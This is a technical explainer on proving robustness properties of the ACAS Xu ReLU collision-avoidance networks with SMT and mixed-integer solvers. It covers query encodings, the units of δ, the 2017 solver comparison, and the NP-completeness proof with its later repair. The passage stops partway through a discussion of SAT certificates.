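# Verifying the advisories of ReLU collision-avoidance networks with SMT solvers

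## The collision-avoidance networks and the question put to a solver

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft to work out whether the two may collide, and if so, it advises turning left or right. The system looks up its advisories in a very large table of numbers. Researchers at Stanford University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory trained small neural networks to reproduce that table in about a thousandth of the space. These networks then became a test case for whether a program can prove that a neural network behaves as it should for every input in some range, including untested ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that this is often possible for networks of this size. Their program is an SMT solver, which decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. Given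 a network and a small region of inputs, it either proves that the advisory is the same throughout the region or returns an input at which the advisory differs.

### From rules to a table

Large airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which became compulsory in the United States after mid-air collisions above San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in a straight line. If the closest approach comes too soon and too near, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, chooses the direction that leaves more vertical room, and picks the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision about eightfold when one of two aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold when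 both do and both respond. (The first author of that review is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) But as the airspace filled up, TCAS began to raise too many needless alerts, and changing any one threshold shifts the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict.

The successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with an optimised table. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the two aircraft, the available advisories, the probability of each next state after each advisory, and a set of rewards and penalties. In the ACAS X model, the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. The penalty is large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

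Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of the possible collision, where the outcome of every state is known. At each earlier state, it scores every advisory by averaging the values of the states that may follow it, weighted by their probabilities. The best score becomes the state's value for the next step back. This produces a table with a score for every advisory in every state.

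Because the sensors are noisy, the onboard computer looks up the advisory scores in the table for several estimates of the aircraft's true state, takes their weighted average, and chooses the advisory with the best result. A replacement for the table therefore has to reproduce the scores, not just the best advisory for each state.

### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. Many of these climb and descend more slowly than airliners, so the system also issues horizontal advisories, which are the only ones the networks handle. There are five: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). Seven variables describe the state. "Ownship" is the aircraft that carries the system.

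| Variable | Meaning | Role in the networks |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | input |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to ownship's heading | input |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to ownship's heading | input |
| v_own | speed of ownship | input |
| v_int | speed of intruder | input |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | fixed for each network (9 values) |
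| a_prev | previous advisory | fixed for each network (5 values) |

The variable τ condenses the whole vertical side of the encounter into one number, which keeps the table from growing even larger. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, dynamic programming produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Keeping fewer states where the scores vary smoothly shrinks it 180-fold, to a grid of 120 million points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers in over 2 GB. That is still too large for certified avionics computers, which would need a table under 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

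Their first replacement was a single network with seven inputs and around 600,000 parameters, which takes up 2.4 MB. It took fifty times as long as the table to produce each advisory, and the system may have to handle up to 30 intruders in the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a separate small network for every combination of τ and previous advisory. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the total as 45 networks, from nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Only one of them has to run for any given state, and the array was about 3% faster than the table. The only reason for the split was hardware. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that it also made proofs about the networks easier, because a solver can take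 the small networks one at a time.

Each of the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues examined takes five inputs and returns five scores, and the lowest score marks the best advisory. Between inputs and scores lie 6 hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The figure of 8 layers that also appears in the Reluplex paper includes the input and output layers. The 300 belongs to the network as a whole, so a hidden layer has 50 on average. (The version that Julian and colleagues describe is a little different, with 6 layers of 45 units, hence 270 ReLUs, and there the highest score wins.)

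A layer does very little. It takes the numbers v from the layer before, multiplies them by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies the ReLU function to each result:

v_new = ReLU(W·v + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

When the sum in a ReLU is positive, the ReLU is active and outputs the sum unchanged. When the sum is negative, the ReLU is inactive and outputs 0. The output layer has no ReLUs and returns its weighted sums as scores. With 50 ReLUs in every hidden layer, each network has 13,305 weights and constants. All 45 networks together have just under 600,000, which take up about 2.4 MB at four bytes each, consistent with the "less than 3MB" in the Reluplex paper.

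Training fits these numbers to the table closely but not exactly. The large single network picked a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million of 120 million. Reaching that rate required a special training penalty. With the ordinary squared error, the network matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close and a small error swaps them. Julian and colleagues raised the penalty for errors in the direction that could cause a swap, and agreement on these advisories rose to 90–94%.

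### The status of the networks

These networks are a research prototype, while the system that the aviation bodies standardised in December 2020 uses tables. The scope of the algorithm volume in EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) covers one module for climb and descend advisories and another for turns, and refers readers elsewhere for how the designers optimised "the lookup tables". The 2025 review by Katz, Moss and colleagues also describes ACAS X as a table, and mentions neural networks only as a way to compress it, explored in recent work.

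Memory remains a problem. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center put the memory needed to embed the reduced horizontal table at 4 GiB or more, against 512 MB in the latest variants of one widely cited make of flight management computer. They still regard a network as a promising way to close that gap, with the table as the standard for checking its correctness. Their experiments use HCAS, a simplified open-source relative of ACAS Xu with 40 networks of three inputs each, so results about HCAS do not carry over to the 45 networks here.

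ACAS X itself is further along. NASA's Ikhana aircraft carried ACAS Xu in successful flight tests in 2014. In 2026 Reliable Robotics, an American maker of autonomous aircraft systems, announced that it had completed flights for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with a detect-and-avoid system based on ACAS X. The FAA was still finalising its certification standards for such systems at the time.

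### What simulation leaves open

Collision-avoidance systems are usually checked by simulating encounters. In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the final array of 45 networks had a near mid-air collision in 1.451 of every 10,000, nearly the same as the table's 1.472. The networks reversed the direction of an advisory somewhat more often (3.1% against 2.7%) and alerted slightly less. In some encounters the network avoided a near-collision that the table did not. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's continuity, since its scores change gradually between states, while the table uses the nearest grid point for every state in between.

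The same continuity makes simulation a weak guarantee. The inputs are real numbers, so a network has infinitely many possible inputs, and a simulation can test only finitely many. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier certification method that simulated 1.5 million encounters. Spread evenly over five inputs, 1.5 million points come to about 17 values per input. Each encounter passes through many states, but even a hundred distinct states per encounter would raise the figure only to about 43, and the encounters would have to cover all 45 networks. Simulations also don't spread their points evenly, because they draw encounters from statistical models of how aircraft fly. This is the right way to estimate how often a system fails, but it leaves unusual parts of the input space thinly covered.

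If a network varied slowly between tested points, this would matter less. But it need not. Take a toy network with one input x, one ReLU and two scores:

- h = max(0, 20x − 10)
- score of clear of conflict = 1 + 5h
- score of weak left = 2

At x = 0.49 the sum inside the ReLU is −0.2, so h is 0 and clear of conflict is selected with a score of 1 against 2. At x = 0.52 the sum is 0.4, the score of clear of conflict rises to 3, and weak left is selected. Changing the input by 0.03 changes the score by 2 because the weights along the way multiply to 100. In a network with six hidden layers, the weights of successive layers multiply together, and the ReLUs that switch on or off between two neighbouring inputs change which weights apply.

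An adversarial input is a slightly changed version of an input that the network handles correctly, for which the network gives a wrong answer. The name suggests an attacker who chooses the change, but an error in the measured distance or angle also changes the input slightly. Some changes of advisory are correct, because a system with five advisories has to switch from one to another somewhere. Near such a border, a tiny difference in angle rightly decides between a weak and a strong turn. The concern is an isolated patch of "weak left" inside a region where the advisory at every simulated point was "clear of conflict".

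### Linear constraints and the either-or of a ReLU

Ruling out a stray patch requires reasoning about all the inputs in a region at once. This is easy for most of a network, because the weighted sums in each layer are linear constraints. A linear constraint requires a weighted sum of variables to equal a constant, or to be at most or at least that constant. Limits on the inputs ("the distance lies between these two values") and comparisons of two scores are also linear constraints. A linear-programming solver determines whether any values satisfy a whole list of such constraints, typically by the simplex method, and is fast even for long lists.

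A ReLU with input z and output h satisfies one of two pairs of linear constraints: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. A linear-programming solver cannot represent this choice because it requires every constraint it receives to hold.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver handles formulas that combine logic with a particular theory, here linear arithmetic. A common design has two parts. One part handles the formula's ands, ors and nots, and picks a side when there is an either-or. The other checks whether the constraints chosen so far can all hold together. If they can't, the first part undoes a choice and tries the other side. The solver returns SAT and the values it found if they make the whole formula true, or UNSAT if no such values exist.

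Suppose we want to verify that the toy network's advisory is clear of conflict for every x from 0.45 to 0.55. We give the solver a formula for the opposite, that weak left has the lower score at some x in this range. If the ReLU is inactive, h = 0 and clear of conflict scores 1 against weak left's 2, so this case contains no counterexample. If the ReLU is active, h = 20x − 10, and weak left has the lower score once x exceeds 0.51. The solver therefore returns SAT with a counterexample such as x = 0.52. For the narrower range from 0.45 to 0.50, the active case allows only x = 0.50, where h = 0 and clear of conflict still has the lower score. Neither case now contains a counterexample, so the solver returns UNSAT, and the property holds at all of the infinitely many points in the range. Verifying one of the ACAS Xu networks is the same kind of problem, with five inputs, five scores and 300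 ReLUs that can each be active or inactive.

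## Writing "the advisory does not change" as a solver query

For the toy network, we picked the range of inputs by hand. For an ACAS Xu network, the range usually comes from a single encounter: take one input, let each of its five values vary a little, and check that the advisory stays the same. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network N δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if

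for every x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ implies N(x) = N(x₀).

N(x) is the advisory that the network gives for x, and the bars stand for the distance between two inputs. The Reluplex paper measures this distance with the maximum norm, which is the largest of the five separate differences:

‖x − x₀‖∞ = max(|ρ − ρ₀|, |θ − θ₀|, |ψ − ψ₀|, |v_own − v_own₀|, |v_int − v_int₀|).

So x is within δ of x₀ if none of its five values is off by more than δ, and all five may be off by the full δ at once. These inputs form a five-dimensional box centred on x₀. A box is easy to describe to a solver because it needs only a lower and an upper limit for each input. Straight-line distance would not work because it involves squares, which are not linear. The sum of the five differences would work with a few extra constraints, as Katz and colleagues note.

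### From the property to four queries

As with the toy network, the query describes a violation, which here is an input inside the box for which the network gives a different advisory. The query consists of the box, the network and the negated property.

The box contributes ten linear constraints, two for each input.

Katz and colleagues encode the network by giving every ReLU two variables, its input z and its output h. One linear equation connects z to the outputs of the previous layer, and the constraint h = max(0, z) connects z to h. With 300 ReLUs and five scores, the encoding has 305 linear equations and 300 ReLU constraints over 610 variables (five inputs, 600 for the ReLUs and five scores).

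For the negated property, we first run the network once on x₀ to find its advisory there. Call this advisory a and its score s_a. The lowest score wins, so the advisory is at risk wherever at least one of the four rivals scores at or below s_a:

s₁ ≤ s_a or s₂ ≤ s_a or s₃ ≤ s_a or s₄ ≤ s_a.

Each of these inequalities is linear, but the "or" between them adds a choice between cases, as a ReLU does. The simplest remedy is to send four queries, one for each rival, with the same box and network but a different last inequality. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for CAISAR, describes the same method. CAISAR translates one specification for several solvers. One of them, Marabou, did not accept an "or" in the property, so CAISAR splits the property, runs Marabou on each piece and combines the answers.

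The toy network has only one rival, so it needs one query. For x₀ = 0.48 and δ = 0.05, this is:

- 0.43 ≤ x ≤ 0.53
- z = 20x − 10
- h = max(0, z)
- s_clear = 1 + 5h
- s_left = 2
- s_left ≤ s_clear

The values x = 0.52, z = 0.4, h = 0.4, s_clear = 3 and s_left = 2 satisfy every line, so the answer is SAT and the network is not 0.05-locally robust at 0.48.

Separate queries also give more information than a single yes or no. Suppose the advisory at x₀ is weak left. If the queries for weak right and strong right return UNSAT and the one for strong left returns SAT, then a small change in the inputs can strengthen the turn but can't reverse it, and these are very different failures for a pilot or an autopilot.

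### Ties

At x = 0.51, both scores of the toy network are exactly 2. Is that a change of advisory? Under the definition that Katz and colleagues use, an output wins only if it strictly beats all the others, so a tied input has no advisory at all and counts as a violation. This fits the solver well. The linear constraints in the Reluplex paper use =, ≤ and ≥ but not < or >, and "the rival scores at or below the original" needs only ≤. (Versions of the simplex method that handle strict inequalities exist, but Katz and colleagues leave them out for simplicity.)

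An onboard program would have to break ties, for example by taking the first advisory in a fixed list. If its rule picks the original advisory, then a tie that the solver returns as a counterexample is a false alarm. But the queries can't miss a real change of advisory. If all four return UNSAT, the original advisory has strictly the lowest score everywhere in the box, so the program never needs the rule for ties.

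The choice between ≤ and < is easy to get wrong. CAISAR's tutorial expresses "clear of conflict is not the lowest score" in two ways that treat ties differently. The explanation requires the score of clear of conflict to be greater than or equal to at least one other score, so a tie for lowest satisfies the property. The code below it counts a tied score as lowest, so the same tie violates the property. Ties may be rare in flight, but a solver can easily return one because the simplex method often stops at values that exactly meet a limit.

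### Why four UNSAT answers are a proof

Suppose that all four queries return UNSAT, but some input x in the box still receives a rival advisory j. Running the network on x gives a value for every z, every h and every score. These values satisfy the equations and the ReLU constraints because the network computes them that way. They also satisfy the input limits, because x is in the box, and s_j ≤ s_a, because j has the lowest score. They are therefore a solution to the query for j, so the solver's UNSAT answer for that query was wrong. If the solver is sound, there is no such x.

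SAT answers are easier to trust than UNSAT answers. The five input values determine every other value in the network, so anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it and comparing the scores. An UNSAT answer has no single input to check, and a mistake anywhere in the solver's search could make it wrong.

### Finding the largest safe δ

The definition does not fix δ. Boxes with the same centre are nested, so a proof for one δ also covers every smaller δ, and a counterexample for one δ also applies to every larger δ. As Katz and colleagues point out, a binary search can therefore find the δ at which the property stops holding, to any chosen precision.

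For the toy network at x₀ = 0.48, start from δ = 0.1, which is unsafe, and keep halving the gap between the largest δ known to be safe and the smallest known to be unsafe:

| δ tested | Upper end of the range | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.53 | SAT |
| 0.025 | 0.505 | UNSAT |
| 0.0375 | 0.5175 | SAT |
| 0.03125 | 0.51125 | SAT |
| 0.028125 | 0.508125 | UNSAT |

After five steps, the limit is known to lie between 0.028 and 0.031. Its true value is 0.03, the distance to the tie at 0.51. There is no largest safe δ, because every value below 0.03 is safe but 0.03 itself includes the tie.

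Narrowing a gap of 0.1 to less than 0.001 takes seven steps, which for an ACAS Xu network means at most 28 queries. It may take fewer, because one SAT answer makes the remaining queries of that step unnecessary. The counterexample can also narrow the gap further. If the solver returns x = 0.52 for δ = 0.05, then δ = 0.04 is unsafe as well, since 0.52 is only 0.04 away from 0.48. A query that times out gives no answer, so the gap may stay wide.

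### What δ means in feet and degrees

The same δ applies to all five inputs, which come in feet, radians and feet per second. In those units, δ = 0.1 would mean an error of about an inch in the distance and nearly 6 degrees in the angles, which would be an odd combination to test. The networks do not take their inputs in those units, however. CAISAR's tutorial notes, citing the original authors, that training used rescaled values, and the code of CAISAR contains the constants. Each input becomes

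rescaled value = (raw value − mean) / range.

A change of δ in the rescaled value is therefore a change of δ times the range in the raw one:

| Input | Mean | Range | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, distance | 19,791 ft | 60,261 ft | 6,026 ft | 603 ft |
| θ, angle to intruder | 0° | 360° | 36° | 3.6° |
| ψ, intruder's heading | 0° | 360° | 36° | 3.6° |
| v_own | 650 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 110 ft/s | 11 ft/s |
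| v_int | 600 ft/s | 1,200 ft/s | 120 ft/s | 12 ft/s |

It is less certain that the δ values in the published robustness tests are in these rescaled units, because the descriptions of the tests give no units, but there is fairly good indirect evidence. Another property from the Reluplex paper, about a distant, slow intruder, sets a minimum distance of 55,947.691 feet, which is a strange number to choose in feet but is 0.6 in CAISAR's rescaled version. The two speed limits in the same property, 1,145 and 60 feet per second, become 0.45 and −0.45. Somebody seems to have chosen round numbers in rescaled units and converted them afterwards. Also, according to Marabou's documentation, the solver by default loads network files of this type without converting the inputs, so users have to write their properties in rescaled units. δ = 0.1 therefore probably means what the table shows, though the papers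 do not confirm it.

If it is right, δ = 0.1 is a large change. It lets the distance be wrong by more than a mile in either direction, and even δ = 0.01 allows a distance error of 603 feet. With δ = 0.1, θ can also be wrong by 36 degrees, which alone moves the apparent position of an intruder 10,000 feet away by about 6,200 feet. Proving that the advisory stays the same across a box this large is a strong result, but a counterexample near the edge may just be a different encounter that calls for a different advisory.

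The encoding allows a different δ for each input, because each input has its own pair of limits. If the sensors measure distance well but angles badly, an engineer could make the box narrow in ρ and wide in θ. The query would be no harder to write, and the result would be easier to relate to an actual aircraft.

Near the edge of the input space, the box can include impossible values such as a negative distance, so its limits have to stop where the valid inputs stop. Angles also need care because −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. This matters when an intruder is coming straight at ownship, because its ψ is then close to 180 degrees. A box extending 3.6 degrees either side of ψ = 178 should reach 181.6, but the network would receive that heading as −178.4. Covering the headings past 180 degrees takes a second box at the other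 end of the range and four more queries.

The box also leaves out τ and the previous advisory, because each network has fixed values for them, and an error in either could switch the system to a different network.

### Choosing the points, and borders between advisories

A local proof covers only one box, so someone has to choose where to put it. Katz and colleagues suggest drawing points at random from a distribution that represents the inputs the system will meet. This is only a partial solution because the space between the boxes remains unchecked. The five rescaled input ranges are each about 1 wide, so covering the whole input space of one network with boxes 0.2 wide (δ = 0.1) would take about 5⁵ = 3,125 of them. With δ = 0.01, it would take about 50⁵, or more than 300 million, for each of the 45 networks.

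Many of those boxes would also fail because they straddle a correct border between two advisories. Such a box contains both advisories, so the solver will return SAT even for a perfect network. Near a border, the largest safe δ only measures how far away the border is. Katz and colleagues therefore expect a large δ deep inside a region and accept a tiny one close to its edge, but someone then has to decide for each point how much robustness is enough. The solver can't settle this, because the query only compares the network's advisory at x with its advisory at x₀ and doesn't specify which of the two is right. To find out whether a counterexample is a stray patch or an ordinary border, someone has to look it up in the original table or ask an expert.

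The comparison with itself has another consequence: a network that gives the same wrong advisory throughout the box passes the test.

### Limiting the change in the scores

To deal with borders, Katz and colleagues propose a second local definition that looks at the scores instead of the advisory. A network is (δ, ε)-locally robust at x₀ if, for every x within δ of x₀ and every advisory i,

|s_i(x) − s_i(x₀)| < ε.

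No score may change by ε or more. The advisory may switch near a border, as long as the scores change gradually.

The encoding again needs one copy of the network. The scores at x₀ are constants that we get by running the network once. A violation means that one of the five scores has gone up or down by at least ε, so there are ten linear possibilities:

s_i(x) ≥ s_i(x₀) + ε or s_i(x) ≤ s_i(x₀) − ε, for i = 1, …, 5.

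This makes ten queries, and the property holds if all ten return UNSAT. The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel. In tests by Katz and colleagues, five machines usually finished three to five times as fast as one.

The new definition does not mention the advisory, but it protects the advisory when the best score has a large enough lead. Suppose that at x₀ the score of every rival j is at least 2ε above that of the best advisory a:

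s_j(x₀) − s_a(x₀) ≥ 2ε.

For any x in the box, the score of a has risen by less than ε and the score of j has fallen by less than ε. So

s_j(x) − s_a(x) > (s_j(x₀) − ε) − (s_a(x₀) + ε) = s_j(x₀) − s_a(x₀) − 2ε ≥ 0.

Every other advisory still scores strictly higher than a, so the advisory is the same throughout the box. With a smaller lead, this may fail. For example, suppose ε = 0.03, a scores 0.10 and j scores 0.15, a lead of 0.05. If a's score rises to 0.129 and j's falls to 0.121, each has changed by only 0.029, but j now has the lower score and becomes the advisory.

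The scale of the scores affects what ε means, but not which advisory is chosen. According to the constants in CAISAR, the raw score is the network's output times 373.95, plus 7.52. All five scores share these constants, so rescaling changes neither their order nor the result of a δ-local robustness check. But if ε refers to the network's direct output, then ε = 0.01 allows a change of 3.7 in the raw scores, and the best advisory needs a lead of about 7.5 for the derivation to apply. The best and second-best scores are often close together, so the lead will be too small at many points.

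Katz and colleagues consider this definition better than the first because it makes sense at any point, including those close to a border. It does, but it tests how much the scores change, and the aircraft acts only on the advisory. In the toy network, the advisory is weak left at both x = 0.55 and x = 0.60, while the score of clear of conflict rises from 6 to 11. This jump violates the second definition for any ε up to 5 but has no effect on the flight. The four queries of the first definition therefore remain the direct test of whether the advisory changes. The second definition is more useful for finding sudden jumps in the scores, and it too leaves the choice of points, δ and ε to the engineer.

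### Comparing every pair of inputs

The third definition removes the need to choose points. A network is (δ, ε)-globally robust in a region D if, for every two inputs x₁ and x₂ in D and every advisory i,

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ implies |s_i(x₁) − s_i(x₂)| < ε.

If D is the whole input space, one proof would establish (δ, ε)-local robustness at every point and, by the argument above, guarantee the advisory wherever the lead is at least 2ε. The definition has to use scores because a global version of "the advisory does not change" would fail for any useful network, since two inputs on either side of a border between advisories can be arbitrarily close.

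Neither x₁ nor x₂ is a known point now, so the scores at both are variables, and the query needs two copies of the network with the same weights. This doubles the problem to 600 ReLUs, 610 linear equations and 1,220 variables. Ten further linear constraints keep the two values in each of the five input pairs within δ of each other. The negated property is again that some score differs by at least ε between the two copies. Only the five cases in which the first copy has the higher score need checking, because swapping the copies turns every other case into one of these.

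The doubling is only part of why a global query is harder to solve than a local one. In a local query the inputs can barely move, so the sums inside many ReLUs can't change sign. The solver can determine in advance that such a ReLU is always active or always inactive in the box, and replace it with a linear equation. When the inputs range over a large region D, the solver can replace far fewer ReLUs this way. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred ReLUs, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

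## Why ReLU activations allow an exact answer and why it is expensive

Each of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network is either active or inactive, and this is the only reason a query about the network is not a linear program. If we fix the state of every ReLU in advance, each one adds only the linear constraints for that state, and the query becomes a single linear program.

Each combination of active and inactive ReLUs corresponds to the set of inputs that produce it. For these inputs, the layers only multiply by constants and add, so each score is a weighted sum of the five inputs plus a constant, and a linear program can search the set for a counterexample. Every input belongs to at least one of these sets, so the query is SAT if any of the linear programs has a solution and UNSAT if none does. There are finitely many combinations and each one gets a definite answer, so with exact arithmetic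 the method is both sound and complete.

Solving a separate linear program for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs is infeasible. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10⁷³ years.

Most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs don't occur for any input. If the toy network had a second ReLU with the sum 10x − 8 next to the first one with 20x − 10, the first would be active above x = 0.5 and the second above x = 0.8. The second could never be active while the first was inactive, so only three of the four combinations would occur. In an ACAS Xu network, each of the 50 ReLUs in the first hidden layer switches along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space. Fifty such boundaries cut the space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Each later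 layer can cut every existing piece into at most 2,369,936 smaller ones, so all six layers together produce at most about 2 × 10³⁸ pieces. That is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still far too many to try one by one, so a usable solver has to rule out large groups of combinations at once.

### Encodings for general-purpose solvers

General-purpose solvers can handle ReLUs if the query spells out the two cases. Katz and colleagues did this in two ways to compare existing solvers with Reluplex. For SMT solvers, they used an if-then-else expression, which in the solvers' common input language looks like this:

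`(assert (= h (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))`

It sets h to z if z is at least 0, and to 0 otherwise. The solver then has to explore the cases itself.

Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs, has no if-then-else of this kind in the format they used, but it allows some variables to take only the values 0 and 1. A linear program with such variables is a mixed-integer program. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two of these variables, b_on and b_off, and chose a very large constant M:

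- b_on + b_off = 1
- h ≥ 0
- z − h ≤ M·b_off
- z − h ≥ −M·b_off
- h ≤ M·b_on
- z ≤ M·b_on

If b_on is 1, then b_off is 0, and the third and fourth lines force h = z. If b_on is 0, the last two lines force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. In each case, the other case's lines still apply, but M makes them too loose to exclude anything. This is called a big-M encoding.

If M is too small, the encoding excludes genuine inputs. For the toy network with x between 0.45 and 0.55, M = 0.1 would only allow sums between −0.1 and 0.1, which means x between 0.495 and 0.505. The solver would return UNSAT and miss the counterexample at x = 0.52. A safe M has to exceed every value the sum can take. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out that such an M is only guaranteed to exist if the query limits every input. A robustness query always does, because its inputs lie in a box.

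A very large M is safe but makes the search harder. A mixed-integer solver usually starts by letting b_on and b_off be fractions, because the result is an ordinary linear program. With M = 1,000 and both variables at 0.5, a sum of z = −0.2 is compatible with any h from 0 to 499.8, although the true value of h is 0. The simplified problem then nearly always has a solution, so the solver can rule out almost nothing until it fixes the variables, one by one, at 0 or 1.

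### The comparison of 2017

Katz and colleagues ran five existing solvers and Reluplex on two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks. They used eight queries to check whether a particular score could reach a given constant, and gave each solver four hours per query. The table gives the times in seconds, with a dash where the solver did not finish.

| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
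| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved. According to its logs, it finished quickly when it could avoid case splits and otherwise ran out of time. The very large M may have contributed to the timeouts. Katz and colleagues attribute the four SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is much slower than Reluplex's rounded arithmetic.

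These results explain why people began to write specialised solvers, but they are a poor guide to what general-purpose solvers, especially mixed-integer solvers, can do today. The test was narrow even in 2017, because all eight queries were satisfiable and the solvers only had to find a solution to each. Proving robustness requires UNSAT answers, for which a solver has to exclude every combination, and the comparison included no UNSAT queries.

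Rüdiger Ehlers described another specialised solver in the same year as Reluplex, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). It uses a solver for true-or-false formulas to choose the case of each ReLU, and a linear approximation of the whole network to help discard bad choices early. He found it much faster than earlier approaches, but it still often timed out on difficult properties.

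### A logic puzzle built from ReLUs

Probably no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth for all ReLU networks, because the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate whose length and checking time grow polynomially, that is, no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm in decades of trying, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

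To show that ReLU queries are this hard, Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". For example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes the whole formula true. Katz and colleagues translate the formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. They build the network from small parts, called gadgets:

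- NOT: 1 − x
- OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃))
- AND: the sum of all the OR outputs, which the query requires to equal the number of clauses

If B and D are true and A and C are false, the sums inside the three clauses are 1, 3 and 1, each OR gadget outputs 1, and the total is 3, as required. If D is false instead, the third clause sums to 0, its gadget outputs 0, and the total is only 2. The ReLU in the OR gadget caps the output at 1, so the second clause, with three true literals, can't make up for a false clause.

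If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the query is SAT exactly when the 3-SAT formula can be made true. A fast algorithm for ReLU queries would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

### The gadget that let everything through

However, a network's inputs are real numbers, and fractions break the construction. If every input is ½, each NOT gadget outputs ½, the inputs to each clause sum to 1.5, and each OR gadget outputs 1. The query is then SAT for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones.

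Katz and colleagues knew that they had to exclude such inputs. They limited each input to the range from 0 to 1 and added another gadget for it, with a small constant ε:

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε).

In the original proof, the gadget's output had to lie between 0 and ε, which was supposed to force x to be within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that it does not. At x = 2ε both terms are 0, so the output is 0, which the query allows. If ε is at most ½, the query allows every x from 0 to 1, including values such as ½ that the gadget was meant to exclude.

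There are two repairs. Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and require the output to be 0. The two ReLUs together give the distance between x and ½, so the output is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The Reluplex team kept their gadget in an extended version of the paper but required its output to lie between ε/2 and ε. An input of 2ε now fails, because its output of 0 is too low, and only inputs within ε/2 of 0 or 1 pass. The OR outputs are then slightly inexact, so the total only has to reach m(1 − ε/2) for m clauses. A false clause can contribute at most 3ε/2, which keeps the total below that limit as long as ε is less than 2/(m + 3).

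The error was in the proof and did not affect Reluplex or its answers. With either repair, the proof shows that the problem is as hard as Katz and colleagues said.

Simpler networks do not escape the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, let sⱼ be the sum inside clause j. Their network computes

y = |x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − max(0, 1 − s₁) − … − max(0, 1 − sₘ),

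with two ReLUs for each absolute value, and the query requires y = n/2. Each absolute value is at most ½ and reaches ½ only at 0 or 1, while each clause that is false subtracts something. So y can reach n/2 only if all the inputs are 0 or 1 and every clause is true. They also prove that the problem stays hard if the weights and constants of the network can take only three values: 0, one positive number and one negative number.

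NP-completeness describes the worst case over all ReLU networks, so it does not prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks are hard to verify. The construction in the proof needs a new input for every variable of the formula, and these networks have only five inputs. A solver may still be quick on the networks that people build.

### One bit per ReLU as a certificate

NP-completeness also requires the problem to belong to NP, so a SAT answer needs a short certificate. Katz and colleagues proposed using the counterexample as the certificate and checking it by running the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and their argument did not rule out cases where every counterexample has an enormous number of digits and could take far too long to check.

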